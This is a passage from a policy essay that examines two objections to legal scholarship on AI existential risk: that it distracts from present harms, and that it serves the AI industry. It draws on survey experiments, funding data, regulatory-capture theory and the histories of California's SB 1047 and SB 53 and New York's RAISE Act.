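Calo's 2017 version of the objection is milder than the one in Undark. He wrote that any risk to humanity would justify some thought and debate, and that how much attention to give a remote but dire threat is a difficult question. He objected to *disproportionate* attention but didn't say what proportion would be right, so it is hard to tell whether a think tank with 28 employees exceeds it.

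Other scholars have made the same complaint more briefly. Two weeks before the extinction statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wrote in *No need to wait for the future* that imagined catastrophes divert attention from real dangers such as biased recruitment software, misinformation and the water that data centres use. Sandra Wachter is a legal scholar and Brent Mittelstadt an ethicist, both at the Oxford Internet Institute. They were responding to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and they offered no evidence that attention had shifted. In September 2026 Chirag Shah, a computing researcher at Calo's university, told FOX 13 Seattle, in *UW professor says real risk of artificial intelligence may already be here*, that extinction was "very far-fetched" and that untested AI was already screening job and college applicants. Shah ranked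 the two risks but did not claim that one takes attention from the other.

### Taking attention and wasting it

Even when resources are finite, attention to existential risk doesn't necessarily reduce attention to present harms. Suppose a legislative committee spends four days a year on AI, all of them on discrimination and privacy. Because of warnings about extinction, it then spends ten days on AI, five of them on catastrophic risk. Present harms now get only half of the committee's AI time, but that is five days instead of four. If the total had risen only to six days, split evenly, present harms would have got three.

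Calo could answer that the committee should have spent all ten days on present harms. That is a separate claim, closer to what economists mean by opportunity cost. It could be true even if present harms had lost nothing, but only if the risk of extinction is too small to justify five days. Calo thinks the risk is low, while somebody who thinks it is 1 percent will consider the five days well spent. Researchers can check whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms without settling how likely extinction is, but they would have to settle that to judge whether the attention is wasted.

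Whether existential risk draws attention from present harms may also depend on the resource. Public concern can expand, because people can start worrying about one thing without ceasing to worry about another. Legislators' time and law journal space are much more limited. Scholars' time is more limited still, since somebody who spends ten years on AI-assisted bioterrorism can't spend the same ten years on police surveillance.

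Whether research funding for existential risk takes money from work on present harms depends on the donor. If the FTX Future Fund had not paid for legal research on AI, it would more likely have paid for work on pandemics than for a lawsuit over a hiring algorithm. But when a public research council with a fixed budget for "AI and society" funds one kind of project, it probably does have less money for the other.

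Calo himself calls the likely spending on white papers, workshops and labs a pittance compared with the cost of reversing AI's effects on workers, inequality and the environment. If he is right, redirecting all of that money to present harms would achieve very little, and the larger loss would have to be political. Voters and legislators who worry about extinction might put less pressure on companies to fix their existing products.

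### The reply that nobody has to choose

Tokson, Arbel and Lin, three of the scholars who proposed systemic regulation, answer the objection in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024). They argue that concerns about present and future harms mostly strengthen each other. They agree with the critics that executives who talk only about long-term risk while fighting regulation are playing down today's dangers.

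They argue that early rules make later ones easier to introduce, because legislators can amend an existing AI law to deal with a new threat instead of starting again. A law that made the government screen new models for present-day harms would also give officials a chance to notice a dangerous system before its release. They also argue that fear of catastrophe can help to pass laws against ordinary harms. It attracts money and political momentum, and it may win over people who don't usually care much about discrimination or privacy.

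Their best example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This can reveal whether the model produces toxic text, and also how easily people can manipulate it, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations and how much dangerous information it contains.

These arguments answer the objection well where one rule serves both purposes. Legislators can pass a single red-teaming law that covers both discrimination and pathogens, and nobody concerned with discrimination loses anything because pathogens are included. But when the law is enforced, testers with 1,000 hours to spend on a model still have to decide how many go to pathogens and how many to its treatment of loan applicants. The law removes the conflict over what to enact but not the conflict over staff and budgets, and Calo's premise about finite resources concerns the latter.

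Some rules also address only existential risk or only present harms. A licensing rule for models trained with very large amounts of computing power would not cover a small program that ranks job applicants. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing that smaller, specialised ones could be just as disruptive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report his reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They add that removing biased and toxic text from training data helps with discrimination but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to reduce that risk.

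Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported". Most of them are philosophers, and one works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They take the objection to be that talk of extinction has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little evidence that it causes any of these. But their version leaves out Calo's starting point, which is that money and attention are limited. They address those limits only in their answer, where they say that resources are "not always zero-sum", but Calo's argument requires only that resources sometimes are.

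The claim about political momentum is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, the two causes may still help each other, but mostly because worries about present harms would build support for laws that also prevent catastrophes, rather than the reverse.

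### Public concern

The best evidence on any part of this dispute concerns public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three survey experiments with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

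The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

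The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Under the distraction hypothesis, ratings of *immediate* harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
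| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Only the first result is clearly different from zero, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis. The second study found a fall of 0.42 points, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. People in that study who had read about extinction seemed to think that bias or job losses would matter somewhat less. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check earlier results like this one, and the fall didn't recur. The third study's figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, which makes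 a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

Participants in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. People evidently still consider harms such as bias and unemployment after reading a few alarming headlines.

The experiments are less informative about opportunity cost. Participants could rate every harm highly, but legislators have to choose which bills to hear first. The first two studies also asked participants to rank the risks, which comes closer to Calo's question, but the published article relies on the ratings. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, treats the study as proof that the distraction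 claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats the finding as evidence against the distraction of individuals and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

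A review from late 2023, which Swoboda and colleagues cite for much of their case, covers more ground with weaker methods. It examines five kinds of evidence: government policy, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI's critics, grants, and the history of environmentalism. The author works in AI governance, feels closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, and wrote for an effective altruist audience. He or she considers each kind of evidence weak on its own but concludes that together they give some reason to doubt the objection.

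The author used search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten of the 14 estimates are indistinguishable from zero. Each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in searches for Emily Bender, a linguist who criticises AI hype, and 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It was also associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for AI ethics. The review mentions copyright as a possible exception to its conclusion but not AI ethics, although the margin of error for that topic also excludes zero.

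The two clear increases were in searches for a critic and a campaign group, and the two clear decreases were in searches for subjects. That would fit a public quarrel that made the critics better known without making people more curious about the harms they study. But the estimates assume that nothing unmeasured affects both sets of searches, and the author admits that something probably does. The Twitter figures have a similar weakness. Bender and two other critics gained followers unusually fast around the time extinction was in the news, which shows that the argument helped their audiences grow, but not that their new followers cared about hiring algorithms.

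### Legislators' time

American politicians do not seem to have neglected present harms in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme risks. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on subjects including deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in the same year he vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

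At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and not on habitat loss or local air pollution. But a critic could reply that air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of the world's deaths, deserves more summits than it gets.

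AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on present harms, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that official language has shifted. It says that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but by September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction. This shows that officials added extinction to the risks they discuss. To show that it displaced something, AlgorithmWatch would need to find a harm that officials stopped working on. Some legislators were also wary of such displacement. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

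Most of this evidence predates the alarm of 2026. That year Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote on X that Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in frontier AI laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Her wording is a much clearer ranking than that of the 2023 statement. In September Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States. Andrea Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for such a ban, describes both bills in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The post and the two bills make Calo's worry more plausible for 2026 than it was when he wrote, though they are no substitute for a count of hearings.

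In UW News' *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026), Calo emphasises a different obstacle: federal attempts to override state AI laws. He says the industry faces almost no regulation, and calls for more technical expertise in government and better protection for whistleblowers. He doesn't mention extinction there or in his conversation with Justin Hendrix (Hendrix (2025), *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*), where he discusses surveillance by immigration officers and reviving an expert office to advise Congress on technology. If present harms go unregulated mainly because federal politicians want to stop the states from acting, less talk of extinction would do little to help. In 2025, LawAI also questioned the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which threatened state rules on present harms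 too.

### Research money

The 2023 review also lists grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru founded, went from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period.

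These organisations clearly didn't lose their main funders in the first months after extinction became a prominent topic. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so a change of mood in May might not affect a grant in August. Ford and the other large funders in the review were also already interested in present harms, so they were the least likely to change course. Donors who were new to AI in 2023 and had to choose between the two causes would be a better test, but the review has no data on them.

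None of the grants was for legal scholarship, either. The known longtermist grants to legal research, such as those to UCLA and the Legal Priorities Project, came from donors who had already chosen the long-term future as their cause, so the money was probably not diverted from work on present harms. LawAI's income in 2024 was much larger, but most of its donors are anonymous, so nobody can tell whether that money was diverted. Calo fears shifts like that of a donor who stops supporting digital civil liberties and supports LawAI instead.

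### Careers and journal space

Neither the experiments nor the review measured effects on scholars' careers or journal space, which matter most to an objection about legal scholarship. LawAI's recruitment provides some indirect evidence about careers. Applications to its research fellowships rose almost tenfold in 2025, and most applicants to its early summer institute were new to longtermism. At least some of these people were therefore not already committed to working on catastrophic risk and might otherwise have gone into privacy or employment law, though others might have joined a commercial firm and worked on neither.

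Researchers could start to test this objection by taking every article on AI in a fixed set of law reviews since 2015, sorting them by subject, and checking whether the number on present harms fell or merely grew more slowly. Both the number and the share would matter. Suppose a journal published two articles a year on AI before ChatGPT, both about discrimination, and now publishes eight, three about catastrophe and five about discrimination or other present harms. The number on present harms would have risen by three a year, while their share of the journal's AI articles would have fallen by more than a third.

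Sorting the articles into those about existential risk and those about present harms would be hard. The article on systemic regulation by Arbel, Tokson and Lin covers biased hiring and consumer privacy as well as engineered pandemics, so counting it as an article about catastrophe would overstate how much attention existential risk draws from present harms. It would also be hard to classify the time Tokson spent on the article. He writes mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches, so the article took him away from one of the subjects on Calo's list, even though it discusses privacy at length.

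Counts of academic posts and grants would help show whether work on existential risk has expanded the field or displaced other research. A researcher could check whether UCLA's law school hired fewer people in other areas of technology law while it had the grant, or whether the fellows were additional hires. It would also help to know what each donor funded before supporting this work. Because interest in AI rose everywhere after ChatGPT, the study would have to compare law schools or journals that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that didn't. If articles on police surveillance or biased hiring became scarcer only in the first group, Calo would have the evidence his argument has lacked since 2016.

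## The objection that the work suits the AI industry

In Undark, Calo also asked why the people who build AI and profit from it were leading the warnings about extinction. He thought these warnings helped their companies. Other critics are more concerned with the laws that follow. Some say AI regulation mostly leaves companies to check themselves, and others say licensing would protect the largest companies from competition.

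These complaints imply different behaviour by AI companies. If talk of extinction helps companies because it costs them nothing, they should welcome the talk and resist any expensive law. But large companies should ask for expensive laws if those laws protect them from small ones. Each complaint could be right about some part of the industry, but they can't both explain the same company's position on the same bill.

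### Cheap warnings and free advertising

Calo respects many of the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, counts some of them as mentors and friends, and thinks most are sincere, but he is almost certain that market forces also played a part. Making AI less biased or less wasteful requires staff and spending that shareholders dislike, while responding to a hypothetical danger requires much less. Investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off members of their privacy, security and ethics teams.

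He also thought the warnings made good advertising. A business or school told that a product could end humanity may conclude that the product is very powerful, and worry less about extinction than about being left behind. Governments might likewise avoid regulation for fear that China would get ahead. Calo found it telling that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if its rules became too burdensome. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, was blunter. She told The Atlantic that talk of futuristic risks distracts from "the thing that really scares these companies", which is regulation now.

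The argument about cost works well against a one-sentence statement, which commits its signatories to nothing, but badly against a proposal that would cost developers a lot. Under Weil's tort proposal, a company could owe a billion dollars in punitive damages for an accident that did far less damage. Tokson, Arbel and Lin, who write about catastrophe themselves, also agree with Calo about executives who invoke distant risks while fighting regulation.

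The advertising argument is harder to judge. Airlines don't attract passengers by discussing crashes, and a warning that frightens customers into buying a product may also frighten legislators into restricting it. Calo's prediction about China has held up better. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri writes that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that removing safety oversight will make their countries secure by helping them dominate AI, a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger regulation. The belief that AI is extremely powerful can therefore lead a government to either weaken regulation or strengthen it, and a scholar who emphasises that power can't control which it chooses.

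### Rules that leave companies to check themselves

Margot Kaminski criticizes the design of AI law in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2022, published in the Boston University Law Review in 2023) and a shorter companion paper, *The Developing Law of AI* (2023). Early AI law scholars mostly asked what should happen when a machine replaces a person, such as who should pay when a driverless car crashes. Legislators instead turned to risk regulation. They want companies to measure and reduce a technology's risks, then accept the remaining risks in exchange for its benefits, whereas a ban tries to prevent the harm altogether.

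Kaminski understands why impact assessments appeal to legislators. Lawsuits over AI are difficult because the harm may be slight but spread across very many people, its cause may be hard to trace, and some of it may not have happened yet. Pollution has the same features, so legislators borrowed the impact assessment from environmental law. A company lists the risks of its system, documents them, reduces them where it can, and then releases the system. Supporters hope that this will make companies more careful, while critics expect companies to treat it as a formality.

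Kaminski gives three examples. Singapore's framework is official guidance that multiplies the severity of a harm by its probability and recommends more human involvement as the result rises. The framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency, is voluntary guidance for organisations on mapping, measuring and managing their risks. The EU AI Act, still a draft when she wrote, was going to be binding, with large penalties. But the draft would have let most providers certify their own systems if the main danger was to fundamental rights, while requiring an outside body to approve AI components in products already subject to safety rules. She finds it strange that the draft was less strict about risks to rights than about risks to safety.

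This approach has known weaknesses, which she calls its "policy baggage". Officials tend to deal with what they can count, so an agency that assesses a facial recognition system will probably reduce its error rate before it considers what it is like to live under constant surveillance. Regulators also struggle to admit ignorance. In one case they treated the chance of buried nuclear waste escaping as zero, although they knew they weren't certain, and the rock turned out to have cracks that let water through. Technical language can also hide moral choices, as when experts choose between mathematical definitions of fairness.

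Risk regulation also usually fails to compensate victims or let them contest a decision. Lawsuits can do both. Lawyers looking for evidence can also force companies to hand over documents that officials might never have seen, a benefit Kaminski thinks regulators overlook. She warns that without tort law, companies may capture the agencies that regulate them.

Kaminski's deepest objection is that risk regulation assumes the technology should exist. Improving the data behind a facial recognition system may make it better at identifying black women, but the police can then use it to watch them more accurately. She uses the law professor Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" to describe this habit of fixing technology without asking whether anybody should use it.

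All of this is about AI law in general, and the three frameworks mainly concern problems such as poor data, bias and opaque decisions. Kaminski also thinks the law requires too little of companies. She ends her own summary in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* by telling regulators to do better than "light-touch risk regulation". She says they neglect tools such as conditional licensing, liability and design mandates (legal requirements about how to build a product).

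The systemic regulation that Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose would provide the licensing, and Weil's proposal would provide the liability. Kaminski's criticism therefore counts in favour of some of the best-known work in AI safety law. It is a stronger objection to rules that let a frontier developer write its own safety plan, run its own tests and decide whether it has passed. Kaminski's criticism also identifies a gap in most plans for preventing catastrophe, which leave out the rights of people affected by automated systems. Licensing a frontier model, for example, does not give someone refused a loan by an algorithm the right to be told that an automated system was involved or to challenge the result, as the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights would have done.

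### Licences and the companies that can afford them

In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the development of advanced AI, as Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recounts. Free-market economists have an explanation for why a company would ask for this. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doesn't question Altman's sincerity but argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of getting government approval much more easily than a startup can.

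If approval cost $20 million per model, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on each approval, while one with $40 million would spend half. The larger company might be willing to pay $20 million to get rid of its smaller competitors.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest legal analysis of this problem. Its eleven authors, mostly lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, examine four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They ask whether each would reduce the harm it targets and whether it would conflict with other goals. They criticise proposals from companies, politicians and campaigners, without singling out longtermists.

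Guha and colleagues begin with an example from 2010. After scientists announced a life form with a synthetic genome, Congress held a hearing and journalists worried about amateurs building bioweapons, but the feared disasters didn't happen. They see the same pattern in the reaction to a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers might work better than controls on language models. The Wikipedia comparison was a fair criticism of claims about the models of 2023, but it is little evidence of what later models add.

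On licensing, they give several reasons to expect trouble:

- Other licensed industries have high barriers to entry. The median cost of bringing a new drug to the American market was $1.141 billion in one study.
- Small models keep catching up with large ones, so a rule based on computing power may miss dangerous models.
- A rule based on the number of users would miss newcomers. Few people had heard of OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.
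- Developers abroad could ignore the rules, and restrictions on openness could prevent outsiders from finding a model's faults.

They consider licensing particularly vulnerable to capture because interest groups have often shaped it. Research on American health care links lobbying by doctors to a greater chance that a state will require licences for medical occupations. By one account, licensing in medicine, plumbing and cosmetology, combined with racist admissions to unions and professional schools, also greatly reduced the number of African Americans in those jobs.

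Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The figure for drugs is an estimate of total investment in research and development, much of which a company would have to make even without regulation. The authors also cite studies in which licensing improved the quality of health care, so a licence can protect patients as well as established doctors.

Legislators can spare startups by regulating only models trained with a great deal of computing power, or only companies with very large revenues. In the example above, the company with $40 million would then pay nothing. This answers much of the objection about competition, but it makes the problem of small, dangerous models worse. Lowering the threshold to catch those models would burden small companies again. Guha and colleagues are right that a regulator can't fully achieve both aims with one number, and somebody who favours a threshold should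 say whether it would be worse to miss a dangerous model or to burden a small company.

The authors still see a role for government. They recommend that companies report harmful incidents, that officials look for ways to oversee outside auditors, and that Congress avoid creating a single agency for all of AI. They also note that Anthropic's voluntary policy of testing models before release could easily turn into a licensing system with audits. That would be convenient for Anthropic, which would already have most of the procedures in place.

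### When companies help to write the rules

The clearest link between AI companies and the legal scholars is a July 2023 paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, including risk assessments before release and scrutiny by outside experts. It also proposed registration and reporting, so that governments could see what developers were doing, and enforcement, possibly through licences. Altman had asked the Senate for a similar combination two months earlier.

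The paper had 24 authors. Several worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and one was Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Others came from universities and research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Noam Kolt was also an author, as was Cullen O'Keefe, who was then at OpenAI and is now LawAI's director of research. Not every author endorsed every claim, according to a note in the paper.

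A critic could reasonably say that the companies were helping to design their own regulation. The authors could reply that in 2023 few people outside those companies had tested a frontier model, so a paper written without insiders would have been less accurate. Both points are fair. The affiliations don't show that the proposals were wrong, but they are a good reason to check whether the proposals spare the companies anything important. The paper left plenty of room for such leniency, because a licence can be a serious obstacle or a formality depending on who writes the test.

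Capture can also happen when everybody is honest. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. In the story behind the name, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and their support makes the ban respectable. Bootleggers support it because they can then sell more illegal alcohol. On this view, a scholar who sincerely fears catastrophe might be a Baptist, and the institute says the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the law directly.

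That goes too far. If drinking on Sundays did kill thousands of people, the ban might be a good law even though bootleggers profited from it. The theory explains why a coalition forms and implies that its members may want different details. It can't show whether AI is dangerous enough to justify the cost of licensing it.

### Cohen's different account of capture

Julie Cohen thinks the richest owners of technology companies want something other than protective regulation. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), she describes a small group of men whose power is unusually personal. Many hold a special class of shares that gives them most of the votes even when they own a minority of the company, so other shareholders can't remove them. Regulators usually fine the company rather than its chief executive. Cohen argues that these men have little reason to compromise.

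Cohen argues that ordinary business leaders have often accepted reform to keep a profitable system stable. Technology's oligarchs, in her view, are less interested in a lasting settlement with regulators, even one that offers the advantages established companies often get from regulation. They mainly want revenue to keep flowing, some of it from the government. She thinks they also have the larger ambition of rebuilding public institutions under their own control. Her example is the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Elon Musk tried to shrink the federal government in 2025. As a review of her article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, puts it, these elites "relocate meaningful rulemaking into private hands".

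If Cohen is right, the licensing argument needs amending. An owner who won't accept oversight even in return for protection from competitors is unlikely to lobby for a strong licensing agency, and would prefer a weak one, a private one, or none. Cohen quotes OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the Trump administration, which asked for protection from "layers of laws and bureaucracy" less than two years after Altman had asked for a new agency.

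Cohen criticises longtermism for giving unproven schemes for remaking society a moral certainty they don't deserve, and for making it seem pointless to ask who will pay for them. She writes that people who think this way see no reason to regulate to slow climate change if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) will solve the problem, and that they see even precautionary regulation of AI as a threat to humanity's future.

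This describes some investors and executives well, but it doesn't fit the scholars at LawAI, who want precautionary regulation. Cohen mentions the fear of extinction only in an aside, where she attributes it to a rival school within longtermism whose entrepreneurs respond by speeding up research on AI "safety" alongside AI itself. She doesn't discuss people who respond by proposing licences, strict liability or a halt. Her argument applies to legal scholarship on catastrophe only where it would hand public decisions to the companies or to private bodies they can influence.

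Some of this scholarship plainly would not suit the AI industry. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether the American government could require licences for AI models and classify some AI research as secret. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with extinction from AI. They conclude that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs but doesn't rule out regulation. Few AI companies would welcome a law that let the government classify their research. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* calls for clear limits on how governments buy, use and instruct AI systems, which could restrict one of the industry's largest customers.

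Scholars don't decide which of their ideas become law, however. Suppose they propose strict liability, licences, outside audits and a duty to publish a safety plan. AI companies fight the first three and accept the fourth, and the legislature passes only the fourth. The scholars' work has then helped produce a law that suits the industry, even though the industry didn't influence what they proposed.

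### What companies did about the state bills

Something like this happened in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill, which did not become law, would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. A year later the legislature passed SB 53, a lighter law on the same subject, and New York followed with the RAISE Act.

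| Bill | Main duties | Positions of leading companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, shutdown capability, outside audits | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave qualified approval after amendments | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Signed, September 2025 |
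| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety plan, incident reports | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Signed with agreed amendments, December 2025 |

SB 1047 is hard to explain as a bill that served large companies. Its threshold exempted almost every startup, so it would have burdened the same companies that are supposed to benefit under the licensing argument, and most of them opposed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, saying that it would hurt startups. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction. OpenAI opposed the bill, although its chief executive had signed that statement. This supports Calo's suspicion of executives and undermines any claim that the campaigners and the companies wanted the same thing.

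Anthropic's part in SB 1047 fits the theory of capture better. The company withheld its support and asked for changes. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then dropped a proposed new agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. After these changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The amendments reduced the bill's cost to Anthropic, but they may also have improved it, since it is difficult to punish a company fairly before anything has gone wrong.

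SB 53 closely resembles the regulation that Kaminski criticises. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law does not require a licence or an outside audit, and it gives victims no new right to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Anthropic already published a framework of this kind, so the law added little to its costs while obliging its rivals to publish one too. That gave Anthropic a commercial reason to endorse SB 53, though a company that cared about safety would also have endorsed it.

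The AI industry was evidently divided over New York's RAISE Act, and OpenAI's leaders may have been too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and OpenAI welcomed the result. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a political group, also backed by Andreessen Horowitz, that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the Act.

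OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly backed two more California bills in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. The original SB 813 is the best example of what Cohen fears, because it would have moved part of a regulator's job to private bodies. It also conflicted with Weil's position that a statute on AI should leave tort claims alone. Arbel and colleagues want regulators themselves to examine a system's objectives and training, and private certification is a poor substitute for that. Some of the leading scholars of catastrophic risk have therefore published positions that would be inconvenient for companies backing this kind of bill.

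Their work fits SB 53 more closely. Kolt had recommended that companies disclose their tests and that the law protect whistleblowers, and SB 53 contains versions of both. He published those ideas before the bill existed, along with others that the state didn't adopt.

### The charge that they want too much regulation

Critics such as Calo worry that alarm about extinction helps the industry, but some people in the industry and the Trump administration think the alarm has done great damage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. Others in the industry accuse donors and nonprofits of paying for a campaign against AI. During its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits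 that had criticised it, to find out whether he or other rivals were funding them. One was Encode, a youth-led group that had campaigned for SB 53.

Sacks and Calo agree that frightening people about AI can be good for an AI company, but Calo expects the fear to lead to too little regulation, while Sacks thinks it has led to too much. The state bills don't give much support to either view. California and New York did pass laws, so the fear led to legislation as well as white papers, but the laws were much weaker than the campaigners wanted and exempted startups from their heaviest duties.

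The industry's hostility also doesn't show that the scholars are independent of it, because a rule can suit Anthropic, annoy Andreessen Horowitz and make little difference to Google. Anyone who says that legal work on catastrophic risk "suits the industry" needs to specify which companies it suits, and compared with what alternative. For example, SB 53 burdens companies more than no regulation would, but less than strict liability would.

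### Telling capture from agreement

A company's endorsement is weak evidence of capture, because companies sometimes support good laws. The order of events is more informative. If a scholar argued for audits in 2021 and a company endorsed them in 2025, the company probably wasn't the source of the idea. If the scholar dropped audits from a proposal soon after the company objected, and gave no new reason, that would be much stronger evidence of capture.

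Drafts of bills are even better evidence. A researcher could list every change that a company requested to SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and newer bills such as Illinois' SB 315, and record which ones legislators made. The researcher could then see whether scholars with ties to the company defended those changes, opposed them or said nothing, and compare them with scholars of similar views who had no such ties. Silence would be difficult to interpret, since most law professors never comment on most amendments, but a consistent difference between the two groups would be hard to explain as agreement on the merits. Testing whether donors, as opposed to companies, influence scholars would require separate evidence.

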